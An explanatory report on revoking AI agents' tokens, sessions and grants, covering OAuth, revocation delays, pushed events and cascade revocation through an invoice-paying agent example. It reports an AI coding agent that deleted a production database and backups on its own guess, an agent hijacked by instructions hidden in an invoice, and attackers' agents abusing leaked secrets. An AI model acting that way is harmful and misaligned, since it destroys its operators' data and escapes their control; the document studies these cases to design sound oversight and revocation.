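# Revoking the Tokens and Sessions of AI Agents

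## What agent tokens and sessions are, and what revoking them means

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions in other systems, usually for a person or an organisation. To read a mailbox or send a payment, the agent needs a credential that the other system accepts. The credential is often a token, a string of characters that stands for a limited permission. Revocation means invalidating a token, or the session or permission behind it, before it expires. Someone might revoke a token because an attacker has taken control of the agent, or because the agent's job is over.

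Agent tokens and sessions come from ordinary web applications. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) defines the standard that current agent protocols build on. Before OAuth, people gave outside applications their password to let them fetch their data. Each application could then reach everything the password opened, and the owner could not revoke one application's access without revoking access for all of them. OAuth gives each application its own credential. Revoking a single agent's access depends on that separation and is difficult where agents share credentials.

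### One invoice, from approval to payment

Dana works in a company's accounts department and uses an accounts-payable agent, which matches invoices against purchase orders and pays the invoices through an outside payment service. The agent starts a sub-agent to read the invoices. A sub-agent is a second agent that works on part of the task with authority derived from the first. In OAuth's terms, Dana is the resource owner, the agent is the client, and the payment service is the resource server, which accepts or refuses each request. The authorization server issues the tokens and can revoke them.

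Suppose an invoice for £4,200 arrives on the agent's first day. The agent sends Dana's browser to the authorization server, where she logs in and approves the agent's access to payments. Her password never reaches the agent. The authorization server records her approval, and this recorded permission is the grant. (Hardt uses the word more narrowly, for the credential that the client exchanges for tokens. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, the standard for cancelling tokens, treat the grant as the thing on which a set of tokens rests.)

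The authorization server issues two tokens based on the grant. The agent attaches the access token to each request it sends to the payment service. It sends the refresh token only to the authorization server, which issues a new access token when the old one expires. When the payment service receives the request to pay £4,200, it checks the access token and pays.

How the payment service checks a token depends on the kind of token. A self-contained token carries its permissions and the issuer's signature, so the payment service can verify it without contacting the authorization server. A reference token is only an identifier, which the payment service must look up at the authorization server each time. As Lodderstedt and colleagues explain, this lookup lets the authorization server stop a token it has already issued. With a self-contained token, the authorization server needs another way to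 notify the payment service of a revocation, or the token needs a short life. The kind of token therefore largely determines the enforcement delay, which is the time from the revocation command until no resource server accepts the token.

Ordinary tokens work for anyone who has a copy. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, describe a sender-constrained alternative. The client holds a private key, and the authorization server binds the token to the matching public key. With every payment request, the client sends a fresh signature over the request's method and address, a timestamp and a hash of the token. A thief who finds the token in a log file cannot produce that signature. But if instructions hidden in an invoice hijack Dana's agent, the genuine client sends the fraudulent payment request with a valid signature. Fett and colleagues discuss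 a closely related attack, in which malicious code running inside a browser application uses the application's key, but they put it out of scope.

Dana's login also created a session, a server's record of a continuing connection with an authenticated party. *OpenID Connect Back-Channel Logout 1.0 incorporating errata set 1* (Jones and Bradley, 2023), a specification for the login layer built on OAuth, ties each session to one browser or device of a logged-in user at one application. Agent developers sometimes use the word for something else. In Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, a post about the AI company's hosting service for agents, a session is a running log of every model call, tool call and result, so deleting it would not log anybody out.

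### The model, the harness and the credentials

The agent has two parts. The model produces text, including structured requests such as "pay supplier 118 £4,200". The harness is the ordinary program that runs the model, holds its credentials and executes those requests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, insists that the model proposes an action and the system around the model has to decide whether to authorise it.

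The token therefore never needs to enter the model's context. In Anthropic's hosted agents, the harness also runs outside the sandbox, the closed environment where the agent's code runs, to keep that code away from the credentials. Arcade, a software vendor, describes the same design as having a vault that stores the tokens and a proxy that handles the authenticated calls. A model told to stop paying invoices is less likely to propose a payment but could still do so. Once the token is revoked, the payment service will reject any payment attempted with it.

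There are three common arrangements for whose credentials the harness uses. In the first, the agent has its own identity. Microsoft's documentation for Entra, its identity service, calls such agents autonomous. They can also have user accounts, for systems that require a user identity. According to Microsoft, the agent identity has no credentials, and the "blueprint", the template from which it was created, obtains tokens on its behalf. Compass Security (2026), a security firm that examined the design, points out that compromising the blueprint's credentials may affect every agent identity made from it. If Dana's company made ten agents from one blueprint and a thief has the blueprint's secret, disabling the accounts-payable agent leaves the other nine exposed. An agent with its own identity also does not depend on Dana's login, so it can keep making payments after she signs out or leaves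 the company.

In the second arrangement, which Dana's agent uses, the user delegates a token. In one version, which Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes, an application passes the signed-in user's token to the blueprint, which exchanges it for one that lets the agent act on her behalf within the permissions she has consented to. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) prefers delegation to letting agents pass as their users, because a delegated credential can name both the person and the agent. The authorization server can then revoke the agent's tokens while Dana keeps working.

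In the third arrangement, the agent has no credential of its own. It uses Dana's logged-in browser, or runs commands in her shell with the keys she keeps there. South warns that agents which control visual interfaces bypass the usual authorization controls on APIs. The requests reach the payment service as Dana's. Hardt was not writing about browser sessions, but his complaint about shared passwords applies here too, because the server can cancel only Dana's own session, which shuts her out as well. Someone could close the browser or kill the agent's program, but neither revokes anything.

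### Four things to cancel

With a delegated token, there are four separate things that someone could cancel: a token, a session, the grant and the agent's registered identity.

Revoking the wrong token can achieve very little. Lodderstedt and colleagues require authorization servers to support the revocation of refresh tokens, but only recommend it for access tokens. If the server revokes the refresh token of Dana's agent and can also revoke access tokens, it should invalidate those based on the same grant. If it can't revoke access tokens, the agent keeps making payments until its current one expires. When asked to revoke an access token, the server may also revoke the refresh token, but it doesn't have to. If the refresh token remains valid, the harness may obtain a new access token a moment later, with barely any noticeable interruption.

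Ending a user's session often doesn't end an agent's access. When Dana logs out, the authorization server can send a signed logout message to the applications where she has a session, and each clears what it has stored about that session. Jones and Bradley say the server should also revoke refresh tokens issued without a property called "offline_access", which lets an application keep working while the user is away, but should normally not revoke those issued with it. An agent that pays invoices overnight needs this property, so its refresh token is meant to keep working after Dana logs out. Auth0's *Refresh Token with Token Flow (/oauth/token) Still Works after Back-Channel Logout*, a support article from a company that sells login services, quotes the same rule to explain why refresh tokens still work after a logout has invalidated their session.

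Withdrawing the grant has a wider effect, because the refresh token depends on the grant and stops working without it. Dana's own session continues, as do any grants her colleagues have made to the same agent. A self-contained access token may also keep working until it expires. The agent stays registered, so it can send Dana back to the approval page, where a hurried click would restore its access. Tokens can also be revoked while the grant remains. In Clinch, a small login-server project, logging out of one connected application revokes all of that application's tokens but keeps the user's consent, so the user can sign back in without authorising the application again.

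Cancelling the registered identity affects every user of the agent, not only Dana. *OAuth 2.0 Dynamic Client Registration Management Protocol* (Richer, Jones and colleagues, 2015), an experimental specification, states that deleting a client's registration invalidates its identifier and secret, so the agent can neither ask for a new approval nor obtain a new token. The server should also immediately invalidate existing grants and tokens, "if possible". A server that cannot do this can follow the specification and still leave a working access token in the harness. The sub-agent may also keep working if it has its own registration and tokens.

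These documents leave many decisions to each server. Lodderstedt and colleagues argue that differing policies on related tokens should cause no trouble, since a client must already handle tokens that fail without warning. That is reasonable for the client, but it is harder on an administrator who has just revoked one token and needs to know whether the payments have stopped, because she has to look up each server's policy to find out.

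### Expiry, logout and other near relations

The events below leave an agent's credentials in quite different states, though people may describe any of them as "switching off" the agent.

| Event | In Dana's case | Can the agent still pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The access token reaches the end of its fixed life | Yes, once the harness has used the refresh token |
| Rotation | The company replaces the agent's secret with a new one | Yes, with the new secret |
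| Suspension | An administrator blocks the agent during an inquiry | Perhaps until its access token expires, and again once the block is lifted |
| Deletion | An administrator erases the agent's registration | Perhaps, until its access token expires |
| Logout | Dana signs out for the day | Yes, if its refresh token has offline access |
| Task cancellation | Dana cancels the March invoice run | Not for that run, but its tokens still work |
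| Stopping the process | An engineer kills the harness | Not until a new harness starts |

A token expires without anyone having to act, but only at the time the server set when it issued the token. In a sample response from Fett and colleagues, an access token lasts 2,677 seconds, or about 45 minutes. An attacker who hijacked the agent in the first minute could use the token for nearly all of that time, and keep access for longer if the harness could still refresh it. Surapani and colleagues note that a token can also remain valid after the task is complete, or expire halfway through it. They list task completion and workflow cancellation among the triggers for revocation. Dana's "cancel" button therefore doesn't revoke any tokens unless someone has built a link from the task to the authorization server.

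Rotation helps against a thief who copied the old secret, once the server stops accepting it. It does nothing against a hijacked agent, because the harness receives the new secret.

Killing the harness may not stop an agent, and it leaves the tokens in the vault valid. Arcade describes the harness in Anthropic's service as stateless, so if it crashes, a new one replays the log and continues where the old one stopped. This is useful for a long invoice run, but if an engineer kills the process in an emergency, the system may treat this as a crash and resume the work.

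Suspension is a reversible block that keeps the agent's identity and records. Microsoft describes how administrators can use policies to temporarily block all agent authentication across an organisation during incident response, without altering the individual agent identities. It advises them to run the policies in report-only mode before enforcing them, which is sensible because the block stops every agent in the company. The block applies when agents authenticate and receive tokens, so it does not by itself deal with an access token that Dana's agent already has.

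### The four states, and why the record stays

Surapani and colleagues consider revoking an agent harder than offboarding an employee, partly because there are so many possible reasons to do it: a changed prompt or model, poisoned memory, a leaked credential, an odd pattern of calls. They propose that an agent should always be in one of four states: registered, active, suspended or retired. This is a recommendation from a literature review, not a tested system. In the example, Dana's agent is registered once the company has recorded its owner, its operator and the tools it may use. It is active while it can obtain tokens and pay, suspended while someone looks into a doubtful payment, and retired when the company replaces it. Revoking a token need not change the agent's state. If the company revokes the agent's tokens after every invoice run, the agent is still active because it can obtain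 new ones.

The retired state lets the company revoke an agent's access without deleting its registration. Suppose the company retires the agent in June, and in November a supplier disputes a payment the agent made in March. The payment service's log shows the agent's identifier, but if the company deleted the registration in June, there may be no record of who was responsible for the agent or what it had permission to do. Surapani and colleagues class an action that nobody can trace to a human sponsor as a security failure in its own right.

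South appears to recommend the opposite. The white paper calls for off-boarding to remove the agent's identity permanently and purge its entitlements from every connected system, so that no dormant account remains for an attacker to revive. That danger comes from the credentials and permissions. An entry stripped of both gives an attacker nothing to log in with, provided that nobody can quietly reactivate it. AuthHero's *RFC 7592 — OAuth 2.0 Dynamic Client Registration Management*, the documentation of a small software project, describes a deletion that works this way. The server rejects token requests from a deleted client as if the client did not exist, but keeps its registration record for audit.

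## How quickly a revoked token stops working

Suppose an administrator at Dana's company revokes the accounts-payable agent's grant after a suspicious payment. The agent's token may still work on some servers for a while. In their standard for token revocation, Lodderstedt and colleagues write that a revoked token becomes invalid immediately and can't be used again, but they allow for a delay before every server has received the update. They ask implementers to keep this delay short but set no limit. A server can also comply with the standard without being able to revoke access tokens at all. Each company therefore has to work out how close its own systems come to immediate revocation.

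This is partly because Lodderstedt and colleagues designed the standard to let applications clean up their tokens when a user logs out or uninstalls them. They state that it does not generally aim to counter token theft and abuse. They forbid the client to use a token after the server confirms that it has been revoked. An honest application will obey that rule, but a hijacked agent may keep trying to use the token, so the payment service itself has to refuse it.

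### Counting the requests that get through

The time during which an agent can do harm has three parts:

time at risk = detection time + decision time + enforcement delay

Detection time runs from the first harmful request until a person or a monitoring system notices it. Decision time runs from then until somebody gives the revocation command. The enforcement delay follows, and if the agent uses several services, the slowest one sets it. For a single service:

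requests accepted after the command = request rate × enforcement delay

Suppose Dana's agent makes four requests a second during an invoice run. The number of requests the payment service accepts after the command depends on how news of revocations reaches the service. This can happen in four main ways, which companies often combine.

### Short-lived tokens

In the simplest mechanism, the authorization server issues self-contained access tokens with a short lifetime, such as five minutes, and doesn't notify the payment service when a grant is revoked. After the administrator revokes the grant, the agent can still pay until its current token expires. The authorization server then refuses to issue a new one.

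The delay is longest if the harness renewed its token just before the command. The agent can then use the token for the full 300 seconds, enough for up to 1,200 requests. If commands arrive at random moments, the average delay is about 150 seconds. Some services also lengthen the delay by accepting tokens slightly past their expiry, to allow for differences between computer clocks.

This mechanism needs little storage, since the payment service keeps no record of individual tokens. If the company had 10,000 such agents, they would send about 33 renewal requests a second to the authorization server. Cutting the token's life to 30 seconds would raise that to about 333. South points out that long tasks may run longer than their access tokens last. An eight-hour invoice run would need 96 five-minute tokens, so the harness must hold a working refresh token all night, which makes the refresh token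 the more valuable one to steal.

### Lookup on every request

Token introspection is the standard way to look up a token at the authorization server. The reply shows whether the token is active and, if so, what it permits. Once the server has recorded a revocation, the next lookup shows the token as inactive. A few requests may still succeed if the server runs on several machines and one has an old copy of the records.

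The authorization server must store the status of every live token and answer a lookup for every request. If 10,000 agents each make four requests a second, the server must answer 40,000 lookups a second, and each payment has to wait for its reply. In *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) argue that the wait is acceptable in most cases, because network access is available almost everywhere and a token that services check entirely offline is extremely hard or even impossible to revoke. Their paper is a design proposal and doesn't measure the wait.

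A cache reduces the load. If the payment service stores each reply for 30 seconds, it needs only one lookup per agent in that time, or about 333 a second for all 10,000 agents. The cache also delays enforcement by up to 30 seconds, during which Dana's agent can make up to 120 requests. The rate of 333 lookups a second applies to a single resource server with one shared cache. If the agents used three services with separate caches, the load could reach 1,000 lookups a second.

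A 30-second cache therefore gives roughly the same delay and load as a 30-second token. But the cache lets the payment service choose which requests need a fresh lookup, which a short-lived token doesn't. For example, the service could use stored replies when the agent reads an invoice and make a fresh lookup before any payment above £1,000.

### Published status lists

A status list lets the payment service go back to checking tokens itself, without querying the authorization server about each one. The authorization server assigns each token a numbered place in a list of bits and writes that number and the list's web address into the token. To revoke the token, the server changes the bit at that place and publishes a new signed copy of the list. The payment service downloads the list from time to time and checks each token against its own copy.

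The list uses one bit per token, so 10,000 tokens take only 1,250 bytes before compression. The payment service downloads the same file no matter how many requests the agents make. The authorization server has to keep each token's place in the list until the token expires.

The delay depends on how often the authorization server publishes a new status list and how often the payment service downloads it. If each happens once a minute, a revocation made just after one list is published won't appear in a list for about a minute, and the payment service may take another minute to download that list. The agent can therefore keep using the token for up to two minutes, long enough to make 480 requests. This is slower than the cached lookup, but it reduces the traffic from each payment service to one download a minute. Status lists are therefore better suited to tokens that last for hours and services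 with many agents than to urgent revocation.

Subramanian and Sengupta describe a more elaborate alternative, the cryptographic accumulator. This is a compact published value that a service can use to check whether a token is still in the set of valid tokens. They concede that the cryptography is complex to manage.

### Pushed events

With pushed events, the authorization server notifies the payment service of a revocation as soon as it happens. The Shared Signals Framework defines how one system sends signed security messages to another, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines specific messages, including one for a revoked session. After the administrator's command, the authorization server sends this message to each subscribed service. The payment service checks the signature, finds the session's tokens and refuses them. If the message takes two seconds to arrive and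 take effect, Dana's agent can make about eight more requests.

Revocation events create almost no traffic while nobody revokes anything, but both sides have more to track. The authorization server needs a list of subscribers and must resend messages that fail to arrive. The payment service must know which tokens belong to which session and remember each revocation until the affected tokens would have expired. Only services that have joined the scheme receive these events. If the agent uses one payment service that receives them and another that relies on five-minute tokens, the agent's enforcement delay is still five minutes.

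In 2013, Lodderstedt and colleagues wrote that fast revocation of self-contained tokens would need some "non-standardized" exchange between the servers. Status lists and events are attempts to standardise that exchange, but they had reached different stages by early 2026. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft standard for revoking all of a user's tokens at once, cites CAEP as a final version 1.0 and the status-list specification as work in progress, then in draft 18. A company that adopts status lists from a draft may have to change its software if later versions differ.

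The figures for the example are:

| Mechanism | Longest delay | Requests accepted after the command | Messages between servers, for 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute token, no lookup | 5 minutes | Up to 1,200 | About 33 renewals a second |
| Lookup on every request | Close to zero | Close to zero | 40,000 lookups a second |
| Lookup with a 30-second cache | 30 seconds | Up to 120 | About 333 lookups a second |
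| Status list, published and fetched every minute | 2 minutes | Up to 480 | One download a minute |
| Event delivered in two seconds | 2 seconds | About 8 | One message for each revocation |

The last three rows assume a single payment service. They also assume that the servers can reach each other.

### When the authorization server cannot be reached

An outage at the authorization server can prevent an administrator from revoking a token. If the server returns a 503 error, meaning it is temporarily unavailable, Lodderstedt and colleagues tell the client to assume that the token still exists and to try again after a reasonable delay. Until a retry succeeds, the administrator needs another way to stop the agent, such as a block at the payment service.

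An outage also affects agents that nobody wants to stop. With short-lived tokens, the payment service keeps accepting current tokens, but no harness can renew its token, so all 10,000 agents stop within five minutes.

If the payment service relies on lookups, it must either refuse requests or accept them unchecked when the authorization server is down. Refusing them makes the authorization server a single point of failure for every agent in the company. Accepting them lets revoked tokens work again until the outage ends, which gives an attacker who holds one a reason to cause an outage. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that malicious clients could try to overload the server through its revocation endpoint.

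The choice should depend on which mistake would do more harm. A supplier can usually wait an hour for £4,200, while the company may never recover a fraudulent payment, so the payment service should refuse the request. A service that only shows purchase orders could reasonably keep using stored replies for a while, but that grace period counts towards the enforcement delay. If the service normally stores replies for 30 seconds but extends this by ten minutes during an outage, a revoked agent could make up to 2,520 requests instead of 120.

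With a status list, the payment service can postpone the choice by using its last copy until that copy expires. The company can also place copies on ordinary web servers, so the list may stay available when the authorization server is down. But the list won't include revocations made after it was last published.

Pushed events fail less visibly. If the connection breaks, the payment service receives no messages, just as it would if no tokens had been revoked. It will keep accepting revoked tokens unless it regularly tests the connection. The Shared Signals Framework provides a test message for this. A short token life also limits the damage from a lost message. If events arrive in two seconds and tokens last five minutes, Dana's agent would normally make about eight more requests after the command, and at most 1,200 if the message never arrived. For an agent that can move money, combining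 pushed events with short-lived tokens seems better than using either alone.

### What published systems promise

Revocation may not be immediate in real systems. A command in Microsoft Graph, the company's programming interface for cloud services, signs a user out of every application by setting a date on the user's account. Refresh tokens and browser cookies from before that date stop working, so the server stores one date per user instead of a list of revoked tokens. But Microsoft warns that "a small delay of a few minutes" may pass before the tokens are revoked. An agent making four requests a second could make 720 requests during a three-minute delay. Microsoft does not say that the command also cancels access tokens already issued, so one that the harness holds may keep working even longer.

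Parecki's draft would let a security tool or a company's login provider ask an authorization server to revoke all of one user's tokens. The server must revoke the refresh tokens and make the user log in again before it issues new ones. Revoking access tokens is optional because Parecki recognises that it may be technically infeasible or too burdensome. If the server accepts the request, it replies with code 204, which means that revocation has begun. A tool that displays "access revoked" on receiving this code would mislead an administrator who needs to know whether the payments have stopped.

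Parecki suggests that, after revoking all the tokens, the authorization server send a CAEP event to callers that need confirmation. This would be valuable in an emergency, but it is optional. Because a server may report success without revoking access tokens, the administrator needs to know which kinds of token the confirmation covers.

The older standard's success code is ambiguous in a different way. Under Lodderstedt and colleagues' rules, the server returns 200 both when it has revoked a token and when the client submitted an invalid one. That makes sense for an application discarding its own tokens, since the token is unusable either way. But if an administrator's script submits a mistyped token, it receives the same 200, and the agent's real token still works.

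Some agent platforms offer a "kill switch" that does not invalidate existing tokens. GDP Labs' *Agent Lifecycle* documents one such platform. Revoking an agent is permanent and prevents anyone from delegating new authority to it, but the tokens it already has are self-contained and remain valid until they expire. They also remain valid when an administrator suspends the agent. GDP Labs discloses this and recommends short token lifetimes. If a company issued one-hour tokens instead, an agent making four requests a second could send up to 14,400 requests after it was revoked.

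### The time before the command

Delivering a revocation faster shortens only the last part of the time at risk. Suppose a monitoring system takes one minute to flag suspicious payments by Dana's agent, and an administrator takes ten minutes to read the alert and decide. With five-minute tokens, the time at risk is up to 16 minutes, or 3,840 requests. Switching to events that arrive in two seconds reduces it to just over 11 minutes, or 2,648 requests. If the company instead kept its five-minute tokens and let the monitoring system order the revocation within five seconds, the total would be about six minutes, or 1,460 requests, which saves about twice as much time as the faster delivery.

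An automated system will sometimes stop an agent that was doing its job. Suspension makes those mistakes easier to undo, since an administrator can lift it in the morning. GDP Labs recommends suspending the agent at once, investigating, and revoking it only if the suspicion proves right. The monitoring system could safely handle the suspension on its own, provided that suspension also stops the tokens the agent already holds from working.

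GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, argues in Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* that a process relying on a human ticket queue will always lose to an automated attacker. GitGuardian has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the timing supports it when an attack takes minutes. The article also advises teams to find out which applications depend on a credential before replacing it, to avoid an outage. Both pieces of advice work only if a team has that information before the emergency. Otherwise, finding the dependent applications adds to the decision time.

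### A deletion in nine seconds

Even instant revocation sometimes comes too late. Jer Crane, founder of the car-rental software company PocketOS, reported in 2026 that an AI coding agent had deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it. According to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent*, which relies largely on Crane's account, the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it. It used a token to send a single deletion request to Railway, the company that hosted the database, and Crane said the incident took nine seconds.

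The outcome would have been the same with any of the four mechanisms, because the harm came from a single request made while the agent's token was valid. To prevent the deletion, somebody would have had to notice the agent's plan, decide to intervene and have Railway refuse the token, all within nine seconds. Revoking the token afterwards could have stopped further deletions. The formula for accepted requests is misleading here because it counts every request equally, although a single deletion can do more damage than thousands of reads.

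A narrower token could have prevented the deletion. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. If the token had worked only there, Railway would have refused the request. A limit on the number of operations would have helped only if it had been zero, because the deletion took a single operation.

Railway eventually recovered the data. Its website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions requested by programs took effect at once. Railway then extended the 48-hour period to those requests. This helps PocketOS more than faster revocation would have, because people now have two days to notice a mistake. A payment service could similarly hold the first payment to any new supplier for a day.

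### An intrusion in five minutes

The second case involves an attacker's agent. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reports that attackers used ARTEX, an open-source tool in which AI agents run security tests, to look for application credentials that developers had exposed in public code. In one attack, an agent began taking data from Azure Key Vault, a Microsoft service for storing secrets, five minutes after the search started.

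Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) stresses that the five-minute attack was one observed case, not an average. It is also unclear which tool the attackers used. GitGuardian's article calls it an ARTEX attack, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* reports that Microsoft attributed it to agent software in general. The timing matters for revocation whichever tool they used.

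The defenders also had less than the full five minutes. The attack began with a search of public code, which the victim had little chance of noticing. The first event in the victim's own systems was the agent's sign-in, later in the five minutes. The defenders had to detect the attack, decide what to do and cut off access in the time that remained. If tokens lasted five minutes and services didn't check whether they had been revoked, a revoked token could have kept working until the attack was over.

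In the same case, GitGuardian notes that some of the agent's requests to the vault failed, and that the agent corrected them and succeeded about 28 seconds later. Even if a monitoring system had ordered revocation as soon as the requests failed, a service with a 30-second cache could still have accepted the corrected ones. A revocation event that reached the service in two seconds would have stopped them, as long as detecting the failures and deciding to revoke took less than 26 seconds in total. A person could hardly have acted that fast, though an automatic rule might have.

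The defenders needed to cancel the application's secret as well as the access token, because the attacker had the secret and could have used it to obtain another token. Even then, revocation would only have stopped further access. The agent kept whatever it had already copied, and any passwords or keys in that data would have worked until somebody cancelled each one.

The best time to revoke the secret was when it first appeared in public, before the search began. The agent would then have found a useless string. Companies often fail to revoke exposed secrets promptly. GitGuardian reports that more than 64% of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked when it tested them again in January 2026. Those secrets were at risk for over three years, so a few minutes of enforcement delay would have made little difference.

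Slower attacks leave more time for revocation. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) describes another campaign in which attackers gained privileged access in under three hours, after more than 151,000 failed sign-ins. A company that needed 16 minutes to detect the attack, decide on a response and enforce it could have interrupted the attackers well before then. Detection was easier because ARTEX does not hide its activity by default. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns that future tools may be stealthier. Detection would then take longer, and faster enforcement would cut a smaller share of the total delay.

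### Scopes and limits on operations

A token's scope (the set of actions it permits) and any limit on its number of operations apply from the first request, whether or not anybody has noticed a problem. With an operation limit, the number of payments a hijacked agent can make after the revocation command is at most the request rate multiplied by the enforcement delay, or what remains of the limit, whichever is smaller.

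Suppose that every request from Dana's agent is a payment and that the company allows 50 payments in each invoice run. A hijacked agent would reach the limit in 12.5 seconds. With five-minute tokens, the limit cuts the number of payments the agent could make after the command from 1,200 to 50. With revocation events that arrive in two seconds, the agent could make only about eight payments after the command, but the limit would still restrict payments in the minutes before it, while the hijacking goes unnoticed. Fifty payments of £4,200 would total £210,000, so the company should also limit the total value. A £10,000 ceiling would allow two such payments and block the third.

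Subramanian and Sengupta propose writing such limits into the token itself. In their example, a traveller gives a coordinating agent a $5,000 holiday budget, and the coordinator gives $1,500 of it to a flight-booking agent. At first, the agents' tokens only let them search for and hold seats and rooms. When the traveller approves the plan, the coordinator revokes those tokens and issues new ones that permit payment. Dana's agent could work the same way, with one token for matching invoices and a short-lived token for paying those she has approved.

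Narrow permissions are hard to set in advance for an agent that is useful because it is flexible. South warns that people who have to approve every exception will face thousands of requests and start approving them by reflex. Limits on number and value are easier to set than a full list of permitted actions. Dana's company, for example, knows roughly how many invoices it pays in a month, even if it can't predict every step the agent will take.

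A limit works only if someone keeps a running total. If two payment services each read a £10,000 budget in the same self-contained token and don't share their totals, the agent can spend £20,000. The services could report to a common counter, but that brings back the lookup that self-contained tokens were meant to avoid. Renewal can also defeat a limit. If the limit of 50 payments applied to each five-minute token, the agent could make 600 payments an hour by renewing it. The company should attach the limit to the grant or the invoice run, so that payments made with a new token add to the existing count.

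## Delegated tokens, sub-agents and work already under way

Revoking a token stops new requests, but it may not affect requests that a service has already accepted. Suppose that at 16:00 on Thursday Dana's agent schedules a £4,200 payment to a supplier for 09:00 on Friday. The payment service checks the agent's access token, accepts the request and queues the payment. At 17:00 an administrator becomes suspicious of the supplier and revokes the agent's grant. The payment service receives the revocation event two seconds later and refuses every further request from the agent, but it still sends the £4,200 at 09:00 on Friday.

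This happens because the program that processes the queue uses the payment service's own credentials and doesn't check the agent's token. The service checked authorisation only once, on Thursday at 16:00, when the token was valid. Zhu and Wang (2026) warn in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that an operation may take effect without another check of the token that authorised it.

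The administrator could cancel the queued payment herself, but she needs a login that the payment service still accepts, and revoking the grant may have disabled the only credential with permission to cancel. The company should therefore keep a separate login for this purpose. Or the payment service could check the grant again just before it sends the money. Each queue entry would have to record the grant that authorized it. The check adds one lookup per payment, which is manageable even for a service that can't look up a token on every request.

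Whether to stop the payment depends on why the company revoked the grant. If it was replacing the agent with a newer one, it still owes the supplier £4,200. If an attacker had hijacked the agent, the payment should be stopped. A payment service that is told only that the grant was revoked can't distinguish these cases, so it would be sensible to hold the payment and ask Dana.

### What else outlasts the token

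Zhu and Wang use the word "carrier" for anything that can preserve, pass on or exercise authority. A queued payment is one example. If the administrator revokes only the agent's access token, several others may remain:

| Carrier | What can still happen | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh token | The harness obtains a new access token | Revoking the grant |
| Sub-agent's token | The sub-agent keeps reading invoices | Revoking that token as well |
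| Timer | A scheduler starts the next invoice run at 02:00 | Deleting the schedule |
| Callback | The payment service contacts the harness when a payment clears, and the harness starts the next one | Removing the callback address |
| Reservation | The payment service turns money it has set aside into a payment | Releasing the reservation |
| New credential or account | Whoever holds it logs in as a different party | Finding it and revoking it |

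Some of these carriers are harmless without a working token. If the scheduler starts the invoice run at 02:00 but the harness can't obtain a token, the run fails. But the timer will work again if Dana later approves the agent, perhaps after everyone has forgotten the timer exists. A timer with its own credential works even without her approval.

### Why cancelling a task may not stop it

The administrator might also cancel the agent's task. Two common agent protocols support this: the Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which agents use outside tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), through which agents hand tasks to one another. According to Zhu and Wang, neither guarantees that the work stops. In MCP, cancellation changes the task's recorded state, and the rest of the system eventually reflects the change. In A2A, the remote agent tries to cancel the task.

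Zhu and Wang think this is a reasonable design, because it may be too late to stop a remote job. The effect of a cancellation depends on how far the task has got. A service can discard a task that it hasn't accepted. An accepted task may already be in a queue, and a running one may have given credentials to a sub-agent. If the task is about to finish, the payment may go through before the cancellation takes effect. Zhu and Wang cite earlier tests of agent frameworks in which tasks kept running after they had been cancelled or had passed their time limit.

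If Dana's screen displays "cancelled", she knows that the other system has received her request and may have tried to act on it. She has to check the payment itself to find out whether the £4,200 will be sent.

### Cascade revocation

A sub-agent with its own tokens can also keep working after its parent has lost access. Cascade revocation means revoking an agent together with the sub-agents and tokens that derive their authority from it. The 2013 token standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues has no command for this, since a client submits one token at a time.

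Chen and Su (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation*, propose such a command. They work for China Mobile, a telecoms company, and submitted their draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. Their request has these fields:

| Field | Required? | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_id` | Yes | The agent to revoke |
| `reason` | Yes | A code, such as SECURITY_INCIDENT, and a description |
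| `cascade_depth` | Yes | How far down to go: 0 for this agent only, −1 for no limit |
| `context` | Recommended | Details of the operation, such as the operator and a request number |
| `revoke_all_tokens` | No | Whether to revoke all the agent's tokens; true by default |
| `revoke_for_duration` | No | The length of a temporary suspension in seconds; without it, the revocation is permanent |
| `revoke_scopes` | No | Permissions to remove |
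| `retain_scopes` | No | Permissions to keep |

If the administrator names the accounts-payable agent and sets the cascade depth to −1, the server revokes that agent, the sub-agent that reads its invoices and any agents the sub-agent has started. A depth of 1 would presumably revoke the sub-agent too but not the agents below it, although Chen and Su explain only 0 and −1. Those lower agents could then keep working for a parent that no longer has access.

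The two fields for permissions allow a partial revocation. The administrator could remove the agent's permission to pay but let it continue matching invoices during an inquiry. The draft isn't entirely clear about how to request this. Because `revoke_all_tokens` is true by default, if a request lists only the payment permission, one server might remove just that permission while another revokes everything. The harness may also hold a self-contained token that already includes permission to pay. The server can't edit that token, so it has to revoke it and issue a narrower one.

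A timed revocation works as a suspension. If the administrator sets it to 86,400 seconds at 17:00 on Friday, it ends at 17:00 on Saturday, even if nobody has investigated the suspicious payment. Chen and Su don't say whether the old tokens then start working again. They also don't offer a suspension that lasts until somebody lifts it, which a company investigating a possible hijacking would normally want. The administrator can choose a very long duration, but the draft has no command for ending it early.

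The server's reply contains much more information than the bare success code of the older standard. In Chen and Su's example, the server reports that it revoked one agent directly and three by cascade, cancelled 15 tokens and sent 15 events. It also names each affected agent and provides a list for failures. An administrator could use this to spot a missing sub-agent. But the reply covers only what the authorization server did, and has no field for whether the payment service now refuses the tokens or whether a payment is still in its queue. Chen and Su also don't define the events the server counts.

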